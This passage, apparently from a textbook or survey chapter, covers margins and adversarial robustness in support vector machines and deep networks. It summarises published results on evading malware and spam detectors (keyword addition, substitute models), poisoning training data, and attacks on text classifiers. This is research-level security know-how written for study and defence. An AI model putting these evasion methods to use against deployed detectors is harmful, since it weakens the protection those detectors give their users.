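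No way of sharing the budget raises the total hinge loss more. A share $c_i$ lowers the score of example $i$ by at most $c_i\|w\|_*$, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the score falls, so the total loss rises by at most $c\|w\|_*$. Splitting the budget equally between the first two examples also gives 2.6. Spending it all on the third gives only 2.4, because that example's score must fall by 0.2 to reach the edge of the strip before its loss starts to rise.

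The usual support vector machine penalises $\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$ instead of $\|w\|$, but this only changes how one sets the constant. If a machine trained with the constant $C$ has weights of length $\|w\|$, it is also the solution for a total budget of $c = \|w\|/C$. A larger $C$, which narrows the strip, therefore corresponds to a smaller budget.

The theorem also lets us interpret the penalty in terms of physical disturbances. The ordinary $\ell_2$ penalty suits disturbances that are equally likely in every direction, and Xu and colleagues recommend a different penalty when some measurements are noisier than others. They suggest setting $c$ to the expected total disturbance if the disturbances follow a known distribution.

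### One budget for the whole training set

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a total budget of $c = 10$. An adversary who shares the budget equally can move each example by 0.01. The theorem also holds for an adversary who may move only one example, by up to 10, because the first half of the proof uses only perturbations of this kind. Once the classifier is in use, an adversary has a separate budget for every input. If each budget is 0.1, 1,000 inputs can move by 100 in total, ten times the total the theorem allows.

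Xu and colleagues deliberately chose a shared budget. If every example could move by the full $c$ at once, they argue, the penalty could be as large as $nc\|w\|_*$, which they regard as far too cautious for ordinary noise. They cite earlier experiments in which regularised classifiers often did better than classifiers with separate budgets when the disturbance was neutral noise. This is a good argument for noisy training data, where 1,000 measurement errors are unlikely all to point in the most harmful direction, but it does not apply to an adversary who chooses that direction for every input.

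Margins can be large even when the shared budget is small, and most of the 1,000 examples may be much further than 0.01 from the boundary. But the theorem does not imply that they are, so one has to measure their distances.

### Separable data and kernels

The theorem assumes that no hyperplane separates the training set. If a classifier puts every training example well beyond the strip, the adversary has to use part of the budget to move an example to the edge of the strip before any loss appears, so the total rises by less than $c\|w\|_*$. The second half of the proof doesn't need the assumption, so for separable data the ordinary loss plus $c\|w\|_*$ is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as Xu and colleagues point out.

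Minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss keeps that loss low but may not minimise it. Suppose the widest possible strip leaves a margin of 2 on each side and $c$ is 0.5. Any separating hyperplane with a margin above 0.5 then has a worst-case loss of zero if its weight vector is long enough. Margins of 0.6 and 2 can therefore both achieve the minimum worst-case loss, and the preference for the wider one comes from the penalty.

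The Gaussian kernel, which is the most common, always separates the training examples in feature space unless the same input appears in both classes, so only the upper bound is available for it. With any kernel, the perturbations in the theorem are displacements in feature space rather than changes to the input.

Xu and colleagues answer this second difficulty with a lemma. Suppose that whenever two inputs are close together,

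$$K(x,x) + K(z,z) - 2K(x,z) \le g(\|x - z\|^2)$$

for some continuous, non-decreasing function $g$ with $g(0) = 0$. The left-hand side is the squared distance between the two images in feature space, so a change $\delta$ to the input moves the image by at most $\sqrt{g(\|\delta\|^2)}$. A classifier that tolerates all displacements of that length in feature space therefore tolerates the change to the input. The Gaussian kernel meets the condition with $g(t) = 2 - 2e^{-t/s^2}$, the same expression that gave the certified radius in the previous section.

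The lemma is correct, but for the Gaussian kernel the tolerated change shrinks in proportion to the kernel width, as the certified radius did. Xu and colleagues also describe a kernel for which the condition fails, with $K(x, z)$ equal to 1 if the inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Any two different inputs are then $\sqrt{2}$ apart in feature space, however similar they are. A support vector machine with this kernel can fit the training set arbitrarily closely and still have a test error of 50%, because it gives the same answer for every input outside the training set. The Gaussian kernel approaches this kernel as its width shrinks to zero.

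### A budget for every example

To prepare for an adversary who can change every input by up to $\epsilon$, one gives each training example its own budget. For a linear classifier, the worst change of size $\epsilon$ lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, so the loss on one example becomes

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y f(x) + \epsilon\|w\|_*\bigr).$$

This is the per-point robust support vector machine. Like the regularised machine, it includes the norm of the weights, but here the norm is inside the maximum. In the example with four training points and weights of length 5, the losses compare as follows.

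| What the adversary may do | Worst-case total loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 |
| Move the examples by 0.1 in total | 2.6 |
| Move each example by up to 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Move the examples by 0.4 in total | 4.1 |

With a budget of 0.1 for each example, the first two losses rise by the full 0.5, the third by 0.3, and the fourth not at all, because that example still scores 2.5 after the worst change. With a total budget of 0.4, the adversary can use all of it on the first example and raise that loss by 2.0. The upper bound on the training loss of a regularised machine with total budget $c$ therefore also holds against an adversary with a budget of $c/n$ for each example. With 1,000 examples and $c = 10$, that is 0.01 for each example. Extending the bound to 0.1 for each example would require $c = 100$, with a penalty that treats every example as if it lay inside the strip.

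The per-point loss is zero for an example that scores at least $1 + \epsilon\|w\|_*$, and such an example is always more than $\epsilon$ from the boundary. The regularised machine still penalises the length of its weights even if every example is far away. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noticed this difference in logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with a smooth loss similar to the hinge loss. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the worst-case loss contains $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ inside the loss function, whereas an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty is added outside it and "fails to deactivate in the case of good margin".

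The difference was large in practice, at least for the neural network on which Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two. Training on perturbed MNIST digits gave good results with $\epsilon = 0.25$. An $\ell_1$ penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with an error of more than 5% on its training set, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. Part of the difference arises because a weight penalty exaggerates what an adversary can do to a network with several layers, so the comparison overstates the difference for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that preparing for perturbations worsens the fit of a model that already fits its training data poorly.

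### Adversarial training of linear classifiers

Adversarial training usually minimises the per-example worst-case loss iteratively. Each step finds the most harmful change to each training example under the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed examples. For a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula gives the most harmful change exactly, so it is possible to prove what the procedure converges to and how quickly.

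With logistic loss and separable data, ordinary gradient descent converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, but it can be extremely slow. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, compare it with adversarial training by the number of steps needed to reach a given $\ell_2$ margin $\alpha$ on the training set, when the largest possible margin is $\gamma > \alpha$. Gradient descent may need exponentially many steps in $1/(\gamma - \alpha)$, whereas adversarial training with budget $\alpha$ needs only polynomially many.

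Their simplest case is the perceptron, a method that adjusts the weights only when it meets an example it has not yet classified with the required margin. If no input is longer than 1, the adversarial version stops after at most

$$\left(\frac{1 + \alpha}{\gamma - \alpha}\right)^2$$

adjustments. With $\gamma = 0.5$ this is 196 for a target of 0.4 and 22,201 for a target of 0.49, so the last small part of the margin is expensive.

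The gradual adjustment is essential. Charles and colleagues consider a procedure that collects all the adversarial examples found so far and in each round retrains to an arbitrary hyperplane that separates them. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because each new hyperplane can have a small margin in a direction that no earlier example has ruled out.

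The gradient method was tested on artificial data with a maximum margin of 1 and on two species from the Iris dataset of flower measurements, where the maximum is about 1.22. With budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, training quickly reached a margin equal to the budget and then slowed down. Ordinary gradient descent generally took much longer to reach the same margins. Both datasets are small and cleanly separable, and the proofs also assume separability.

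For $\ell_2$ perturbations with equal budgets, running adversarial training for long enough thus leads to the boundary of the hard-margin support vector machine. Salehi and Hassibi prove that with unequal budgets it leads to their robust max-margin classifier, though the error in direction shrinks only logarithmically with the number of steps. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, it leads to the direction with the largest $\ell_2$ margin after every training example has moved by the worst $\ell_\infty$ change. In the earlier example with four mirrored points and a budget of 0.25, the adversary can reduce the second reading of the nearest examples to zero, and the robust direction is $(1, 0)$ instead of $(2, 1)$.

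Earlier proofs for the $\ell_\infty$ case required exponentially small step sizes when there are many inputs. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, remove this condition and prove convergence for any constant step size, as long as some hyperplane still separates the training set after the worst changes. The error in direction after $t$ steps is of order $\ln \ln t/\ln t$, and they show that this rate cannot be improved on the two unmirrored points of that example, with a boundary through the origin. For those points, the formula gives an error of about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

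The training loss may not show how much more training is needed. On a fixed dataset it eventually falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$. However, for any sufficiently large number of steps $T$, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps is still above a constant that depends only on the budget, whatever the step size, so no number of steps is enough for every problem. The dataset has a single example with one large reading and a huge number of readings smaller than the budget. The weights on the small readings keep jumping back and forth across zero, and together they raise the loss more than the growing weight on the large reading lowers it. The loss on such a dataset also goes up again infinitely often.

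### From training examples to new inputs

Everything so far concerns distances from training examples to the boundary. A classifier with a larger robust margin on the training set can be less robust on other inputs, so the third premise of the safety argument, that these margins carry over to new inputs, can fail.

*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) analyses a linear case in which the adversary can change only the one reading that carries information about the class. The robust max-margin classifier is then the ordinary max-margin classifier for a training set in which that reading has been shifted towards the other class. Suppose the informative reading is 4 in one class and $-4$ in the other, and 1,700 other readings are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. With only 100 training examples, some combination of the noise readings also separates the training set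 by chance, with a margin of about 4. Ordinary training gives the informative reading and this combination equal weight.

Now suppose the adversary can change the informative reading by up to 3. After the worst change, that reading is worth only 1 on the training set, so robust training gives the combination of noise readings four times as much weight as the informative reading. This raises the training-set margin under attack from 3.5 to 4.1. On new inputs the combination is worthless, and the classifier's accuracy under the same attack falls from 84% to 60%. A larger training set would reduce the problem, because noise readings are less likely to separate many examples by chance.

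Xu and colleagues answer the objection that their theorem covers only training examples by treating each new example as a perturbed copy of a training example. Their proof divides the input space into cells so small that two points in the same cell are at most $c$ apart. It then pairs each new example, where possible, with a training example of the same class in the same cell. The expected error is at most the average hinge loss on the training set, plus $c\|w\|$, plus the share of new examples left unpaired, which goes to zero as the training set grows. Each new example may differ from its partner by the full $c$, so here they use a budget for each example after all, and add the penalty $c\|w\|$ to the average loss instead of the total.

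This result is of little use for a training set of ordinary size because there are so many cells. With ten inputs between 0 and 1 and $c = 0.5$, there are seven cells along each axis and about 565 million in all, counting the two classes separately. The bound in the proof limits the unpaired share to 10% only when there are about 300 billion training examples. Fewer may be enough in practice if real inputs fall in only a few of the cells. The result also assumes that new examples are drawn from the same source as the training data and have not been tampered with, so while it explains why a regularised machine generalises, it does not bound the machine's error under attack.

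Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, do bound the error under attack. For a linear classifier and an $\ell_2$ budget $\xi$, their loss on a training example is zero only if its score is at least $2\xi$ times an upper limit on the length of the weights, which puts it at least twice the budget from the boundary. If all $n$ training examples achieve this and no input is longer than $u$ (with the constant 1 counted as an extra coordinate), their results imply that with 95% probability over the choice of training set, the share of new inputs that are wrong or that an adversary can make wrong is at most about

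$$\frac{2u}{\xi\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and a budget of one tenth of $u$, this bound is 21%. With a budget of one hundredth of $u$, it exceeds 100% and is useless. A weaker adversary is easier to resist, but the bound is looser because a narrower strip leaves more hyperplanes that could have fitted the training set by luck.

Even a small bound of this kind describes the population of inputs as a whole. A bound of 1% does not identify which inputs make up the 1%, and a future input may be one of them. A hyperplane has inputs arbitrarily close to it on both sides, whatever method produced it. Guaranteeing a margin at every future input would require knowing that none will fall near the boundary, and the training examples cannot establish that for either the regularised machine or the per-point robust one.

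## Attacks on support vector machines and the choice of distance

Support vector machines maximise the margin in the $\ell_2$ norm, but a different norm may better describe what an attacker can change. A spammer who wants the message to stay readable changes a few words completely, whereas somebody tampering with an image may change every pixel slightly. The same classifier can have a large margin against one of these attackers and a tiny margin against the other.

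### One margin in three norms

Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.01 to each of an image's 10,000 pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1, and that the image scores 1. The weights have an $\ell_2$ length of 1, so the $\ell_2$ margin is 1. Their absolute values add up to 100, so the $\ell_\infty$ margin is only 0.01, and an attacker can change the decision by shifting every pixel by about 2.5 of its 255 grey levels, which nobody would notice. The largest weight is 0.01, so the $\ell_1$ margin is 100, and an attacker who changes pixels from one extreme to the other has to change at least 100 of them.

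A second classifier gives one feature a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. An input with a score of 1 then has a margin of 1 in all three norms. Its $\ell_2$ margin is the same as under the first classifier, so that margin alone does not show that the second classifier is 100 times as robust to small changes in every feature and a hundredth as robust to large changes in a few.

### Matching the penalty to the attacker

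An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can lower a linear score by $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, so training should keep $\|w\|_*$, the dual norm of the weights, small. The equivalence theorem of Xu and colleagues gives the same prescription for classes that overlap. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) applied this prescription to security in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. The standard $\ell_2$ penalty suits an attacker limited in $\ell_2$ norm. Training should instead penalise the largest absolute weight, $\|w\|_\infty$, against an $\ell_1$ attacker, who changes few features, and the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$, against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who changes many features slightly.

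Suppose two sensors read $(1, 0.5)$ for one class and $(-1, -0.5)$ for the other. The table gives the weights that minimise each penalty while keeping the scores at 1 and $-1$, with the resulting margins.

| Penalty | Weights | $\ell_1$ margin | $\ell_2$ margin | $\ell_\infty$ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\|w\|_\infty$ | (0.67, 0.67) | **1.50** | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| $\|w\|_2$ | (0.80, 0.40) | 1.25 | **1.12** | 0.83 |
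| $\|w\|_1$ | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |

Penalising the largest weight makes the weights even, because raising a smaller weight does not increase the penalty until that weight equals the largest. An attacker then gains equally from changing either sensor's reading. Penalising the sum of the weights puts all the weight on the sensor that separates the classes best, so an attacker who can change both readings gains nothing from changing the other sensor's.

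A classifier runs faster on a phone or an embedded controller if most of its weights are zero, but the $\|w\|_\infty$ penalty makes the weights more even and leaves few of them at zero. Demontis and colleagues therefore also propose an "octagonal" penalty, $(1-\rho)\|w\|_1 + \rho\|w\|_\infty$, in which a larger $\rho$ gives more protection against sparse attacks but fewer zero weights.

### Evading malware and spam detectors

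In the classic experiments, reported in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) tested detectors of malicious PDF files. They described each file by how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in it. Their attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removal tends to break the file. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half for training and half for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. They set the threshold so that 0.5% of harmless files raised a false alarm, and measured the share of malicious files that the detector missed.

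The linear support vector machine missed almost all the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions, whatever the value of $C$. The $\ell_1$ formula explains why. Each addition increases the distance by the same amount, so the attacker can use them all on the keyword that lowers the score most, up to the cap on its count. An $\ell_2$ penalty does little to stop one keyword from having much more weight than the others.

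Machines with a Gaussian kernel resisted the attack better, but part of this apparent robustness came from a weakness in the attack. An attack that only tries to lower the score can end in a region with few training files, where the score is nearly flat but still in the malicious range. When Biggio and colleagues also steered the attack towards regions with many harmless files, it succeeded significantly more often against at least one of the Gaussian machines. The change had an even larger effect on attacks against small neural networks, which had looked the most robust.

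Keeping the detector secret gave little protection. An attacker who trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real detector did only slightly worse than one who knew the detector completely. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) also reports that attackers can reliably evade kernel machines using a substitute.

Demontis and colleagues tested whether matching the penalty to the attacker helps. Their spam data came from a public collection of about 75,000 emails, each represented by the presence or absence of 200 terms. Their PDF data had about 11,500 files, each represented by counts of 114 keywords. Five times, they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples from each collection, trained on half, and attacked the malicious examples in the other half. The attacker could add or remove terms in the emails but only add keywords to the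 PDFs. As the number of changes grew, the machine with the $\|w\|_\infty$ penalty lost accuracy more slowly than the standard machine and those with sparser weights.

They also measured how even the weights were, but this did not always predict which machine would resist attack better. On the PDF data, the octagonal machine had less even weights than the standard one but was more resistant. The measure includes every weight, whereas an attacker who can only add keywords can use only the weights that count towards "harmless". The dual norm should therefore cover only the changes the attacker can make.

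The most detailed test is in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017), which studied Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin runs a linear support vector machine on a list of an app's properties, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions its code calls. Each property is present or absent, so the $\ell_1$ size of a change is the number of properties changed. The dataset had 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. Each of ten runs trained the detector on 30,000 apps, using the 10,000 most informative properties. The attacker could add any property. In some tests, the attacker could also remove properties from the code, but not from the app's manifest, because that would break the app.

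The secure support vector machine keeps the usual objective but puts upper and lower limits on every weight. Its largest weight averaged 0.5, compared with about 2.5 in the standard machine. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the standard machine's detection rate fell to 60% after two chosen changes, and the secure machine's fell to the same level after fifteen. The study reports this as a roughly tenfold improvement, though the ratio of fifteen to two is 7.5. Without an attack, the secure machine detected only slightly less malware than the best detector in the comparison, which caught over 96%.

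Changes not aimed at the detector reduced detection much less. Demontis and colleagues ran malicious apps through a commercial tool that disguises code, and its most invasive setting encrypts nearly all of an app's own code. Detection never fell below 90%, even for the standard machine, whose detection rate fell to 60% after two well-chosen changes. The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ describes this difference between random and chosen changes, although disguising code is not random noise in the mathematical sense.

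Evenly distributed weights no longer help once the attacker can make enough changes. After many changes, the malicious apps had almost the same properties as harmless ones, so no classifier could have separated them using those properties. The remedy then is to find properties that are harder to fake.

With a Gaussian kernel, the score far from all the training data approaches $b$. If $b$ is on the "harmless" side, a malicious file can evade the detector by looking unlike known malware, even if it doesn't resemble a harmless file. Biggio and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with a linear machine trained to tell 3 from 7, which classified an altered 3 as a 7 although the image looked only faintly like a 7. They suggest enclosing the legitimate class more tightly, though this increases false alarms.

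Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, developed this idea. They weighted one kind of error more heavily than the other and adjusted the kernel so that the boundary enclosed the legitimate data better, which improved security in their tests on spam and PDF malware. They also found that the choice of kernel was crucial and that a suitable penalty could improve linear machines drastically. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, shows the reversal between norms on images of the digits 8 and 9. The $\|w\|_\infty$ machine was more robust to attacks that changed a few pixels a lot, while the standard machine was more robust to attacks that changed many pixels a little.

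### Adversarial training with kernels

One can also train a kernel machine directly against attacks on its inputs. This is difficult because the permitted changes form a ball around the input but an irregular shape in feature space. *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (Wu, Hu and Gu, 2021) replaces that shape with a ball that contains it, whose radius $\epsilon'$ comes from the lemma of Xu and colleagues. The training loss is the per-point robust loss, $\max(0, 1 - yf(x) + \epsilon'\|w\|)$. This loss overestimates what the attacker can do, because much of the ball corresponds to no possible input.

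The published derivation contains a sign error. It subtracts $\epsilon'\|w\|$ instead of adding it, which gives the loss after the most favourable change instead of the most harmful one, and the update rule for the weights has the same error. Wu and colleagues report that their method resists several attacks on pairs of image classes. If their code follows the printed formula, those results do not test worst-case training, because the subtracted term lowers the loss as the weight vector gets longer. The gradient penalty of Yadav and colleagues does not use the ball in feature space.

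### Tilted boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an influential explanation of why a classifier that separates the classes well might still have small margins. When there are many inputs, a tiny change to each one adds up to a large change in a linear score. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of inputs, so the change need not grow relative to the score.

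They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s, at the original 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little noise added. Linear support vector machines had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Causing them to misclassify 99% of the test images required changes with an $\ell_2$ length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, even though the large images have 51 times as many pixels. This doesn't conflict with the example with 10,000 equal weights, because that example holds the $\ell_2$ margin at 1, whereas enlarging an image also increases the $\ell_2$ distance between the classes.

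Their second counterexample uses images whose left half is noise and whose right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half. An image reaches the boundary only when its right half is grey, and a person would also place such an image between the classes. The problem therefore has no adversarial examples, even though the classifier is linear and each image has 10,000 dimensions.

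Tanay and Griffin argue instead that small margins come from a tilted boundary. Real data hardly vary in some directions, and a boundary that tilts towards one of them can run close to the data while still separating the classes correctly. Test data also vary little in that direction, so accuracy stays high, but an attacker can move an input along it.

A small example shows how training can cause this. Suppose ten normal machines all have readings $(-1, 0)$ and ten faulty ones $(1, 0)$. The best boundary ignores the second reading and is a distance of 1 from every example. If we then add one noisy example, a faulty machine with readings $(-1, 0.1)$, the soft-margin solution depends on $C$ as follows.

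| $C$ | Weights | Tilt | Distance of the 20 ordinary examples from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.1) | 6° | 0.995 |
| 10 | (1, 1) | 45° | 0.71 |
| 100 | (1, 10) | 84° | 0.10 |
| 200 or more | (1, 20) | 87° | 0.05 |

The SVM classifies the noisy example correctly only if $C$ is above 100. At such values the boundary is nearly parallel to the line between the two groups, and a change of about 0.1 in the second reading is enough to make the SVM classify a normal machine as faulty. With $C$ at 200 or more, the solution is the hard-margin SVM, which has the largest possible minimum margin for these 21 examples, 0.05.

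*A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, a later article on the same idea, gives a formula for the effect. If the two classes have equally many examples and their means are $D$ apart, the average distance from the examples to the boundary is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} D \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the line through the two means, and misclassified examples count as negative. With $D = 10$, the average is 5 at no tilt, 2.5 at 60° and 0.44 at 85°.

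The article tests this on every pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 training images per class and 81 strengths of the $\ell_2$ penalty. Under a strong penalty, the weights pointed along the line between the two class means, and the average distance from the data to the boundary was greatest. As the penalty weakened, the boundary tilted to fit the last few training errors and the average distance shrank. The error rate on new images was lowest at an intermediate penalty, so the boundary furthest from the data on average was not the most accurate. Tilting was a greater problem for pairs that are hard to separate, such as 7 and 9, than for easy pairs such as 0 and 1.

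This account is convincing for linear machines, and it gives a good reason not to raise $C$ just to fit a few difficult training examples. It explains less about deep networks, because their boundaries are curved and no single angle describes them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt in networks too.

### Minimum margin or average margin

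The example with the noisy machine also shows that the boundary with the largest minimum margin can differ from the one with the largest average margin. The hard-margin boundary's minimum and average margins are both 0.05. The untilted boundary misclassifies the noisy example, so its minimum is $-1$, but its average is 0.90, and most people would prefer it.

Wu and Yu (2019) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that the average margin is a better guide to robustness than the minimum margin. They trained logistic regression to separate 0s from 1s in MNIST. During training, the minimum margin rose towards that of the support vector machine while the average margin fell, so most images moved closer to the boundary. They saw the same pattern in neural networks, and then added a term to the training objective that rewards a larger average margin. The table gives some of their MNIST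 accuracies under PGD attacks in the $\ell_2$ norm.

| Network and training | Average margin (estimated) | No attack | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, standard | 0.80 | 98.2% | 49.2% | 5.1% |
| One hidden layer, average-margin term | 1.41 | 96.0% | 81.0% | 38.4% |
| Convolutional, standard | 1.01 | 99.1% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Convolutional, Lipschitz penalty | 1.34 | 99.3% | 87.8% | 27.0% |
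| Convolutional, average-margin term | 1.40 | 99.3% | 97.6% | 97.3% |

The networks with one hidden layer support the argument, but the convolutional ones don't. The convolutional network with the Lipschitz penalty has a larger average margin than the standard one but does far worse at a budget of 2. The figures for the standard convolutional network are also hard to reconcile. If 87.5% of images withstood every change of length 2, the average margin over all images would be at least about 1.7, but the estimate is 1.01. Either the estimate is much too low or the attack missed many harmful changes. The second seems quite likely, since doubling the budget from 1 to 2 reduced the share of images that withstood the attack by only three percentage points.

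Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, add an average-margin term to the support vector machine and prove that it can improve both accuracy and robustness. In their constructed example, half of the inputs lie far out, at $(10, 0)$ for one class and $(-10, 0)$ for the other. The rest lie at $(1, 2)$ or $(1, -2)$ for the first class and at the negatives of these points for the second. If all the nearer training examples happen to be at $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, the standard machine relies mostly on the second coordinate, with weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, and misclassifies every input at $(1, -2)$. With the average-margin term, the far examples also affect the weights, which become proportional to $(11, 2)$. The error rates on new inputs under an $\ell_2$ attack are as follows.

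| Attack budget | Standard machine | With average-margin term |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.63 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.63 to 1.34 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.34 to 2.24 | 25% | 50% |
| 2.24 to 4.47 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.47 to 9.84 | 100% | 50% |

The average-margin term helps against weak and very strong attackers and hurts against those in between. The example depends on an unlucky training set, which becomes rarer as the set grows, but it shows why neither the minimum margin nor the average margin is enough to judge robustness. A single data point can determine the minimum, and inputs already far from the boundary can raise the average without making any other input safer. A developer who knows the attacker's budget should instead report the share of inputs that the classifier gets right with a margin above that budget.

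### Altered training data

Margins concern changes to an input after training. They give no protection against an attacker who can alter the training data, because this moves the boundary. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained linear machines on 100 images of two digits, then added one mislabelled image optimised to do the most damage. In their example runs, the error rate on new images rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training set was small, and the attacker knew its contents and could choose the added image's label. Choosing the label is harder when trusted people do the labelling.

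### Distances between meanings

Most of this work assumes that a norm describes the attacker's limits. Text has no obvious norm, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording may preserve it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use a second model to measure how much a text has changed. This reference model and the classifier under attack each turn a text into a vector. The attacker may use any paraphrase that moves the reference model's vector by at most $\eta$, and succeeds if the paraphrase moves the classifier's vector across a flat boundary.

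The danger at a given text depends on how much further a paraphrase can move the classifier's numbers than the reference model's. For small changes, the square of the largest such ratio is the text's attackability index, $\lambda^*$. A paraphrase within the budget can then move the classifier's numbers by at most about $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$, so the decision is safe, to a first approximation, if

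$$\text{margin} - \eta\sqrt{\lambda^*} > 0.$$

With a budget of 0.3, a text with a margin of 2 is safe if $\lambda^*$ is 4, because the numbers can move by only 0.6. If $\lambda^*$ is 100, they can move by 3, so the same margin may not be enough. For a particular classifier, only movement towards its boundary matters, which gives a sharper condition. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove bounds for families of classifiers, and these bounds subtract a penalty of this kind from the ordinary margin.

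The penalty plays the same role as $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ does for a linear classifier, except that it varies from text to text. Two texts with equal margins in the classifier's internal representation can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. The theory treats paraphrases as continuous, whereas a real attacker searches a finite list. Finding a paraphrase that changes the decision shows that the text is vulnerable, but a failed search establishes safety only if the list covers the neighbourhood densely enough. The budget also depends on how the reference model measures distance, so the guarantee does not cover a faithful paraphrase that this model places far from the original.

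## Margins in deep networks

A deep network computes its scores through many layers. Ordinary training rewards large gaps between those scores, but not large distances between inputs and the decision boundary. A network can therefore be very confident about a decision that a tiny change to the input would reverse.

### Confidence and distance

Write $q(x)$ for a network's output margin, the gap between its two highest class scores, and let $L$ be the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, so that a change $\delta$ to the input moves the list by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The shortest move that closes the gap lowers the top score by $q/2$ and raises the runner-up by $q/2$, which has length $q/\sqrt{2}$. No $\ell_2$ change smaller than

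$$r = \frac{q(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can therefore alter the decision. With a gap of 3 and $L = 1$, the certified radius is 2.12. With the same gap and $L = 1{,}000$, it is 0.002. If there are only two classes, both networks report a confidence of 95% (under softmax, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities).

A deep network can easily have a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. If each of ten layers doubles the length of a change in some direction, and these directions line up from layer to layer, the network multiplies the change by 1,024. As in a linear classifier, confidence can grow without the boundary moving. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In a ten-layer ReLU network without constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies every score by 1,024 and changes no decision. Once the network classifies all its training examples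 correctly, doubling the weights this way lowers the training loss.

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant $L$ is NP-hard even for two layers, so it is usually bounded by multiplying together a bound for each layer. The product can be much too large. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together multiply distances by only 10. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), such bounds are vacuous for standard pretrained networks.

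Attacks show that the decision boundary is close to the inputs, so small certified radii are not due only to loose bounds. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, attacked small convolutional networks that classified about 79% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With an ordinary final layer, the average $\ell_2$ change needed to alter a decision was below 0.194. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, a change of that size would alter each number by less than one of the 255 grey levels.

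On MNIST, the attack needed an average change of 0.91 whether the network kept its original final layer or used a linear support vector machine trained on its internal features. Maximizing the margin in feature space did not increase the input margin here, because nothing limited how far a small change to the image could move the features.

### The margin that ordinary training maximises

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient training with the logistic loss leads linear classifiers to the maximum-margin boundary on separable data, even though the loss has no explicit margin term. This preference, which comes from the training method rather than the objective, is called implicit bias. One might hope that it also gives deep networks large input margins.

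Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. A two-layer ReLU network is homogeneous with power 2. Write $\theta$ for the list of all the weights and constants in the network and $N_\theta(x)$ for its score. Suppose training uses the logistic or exponential loss, takes infinitesimally small steps, and has reached a point where every training example is classified correctly. The direction of $\theta$ then tends towards a solution of the first-order conditions (a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT point) of

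$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

A KKT point need not be optimal, even locally. *Position* (2026) notes that Lyu and Li also saw the corresponding margin keep growing during training on MNIST and CIFAR.

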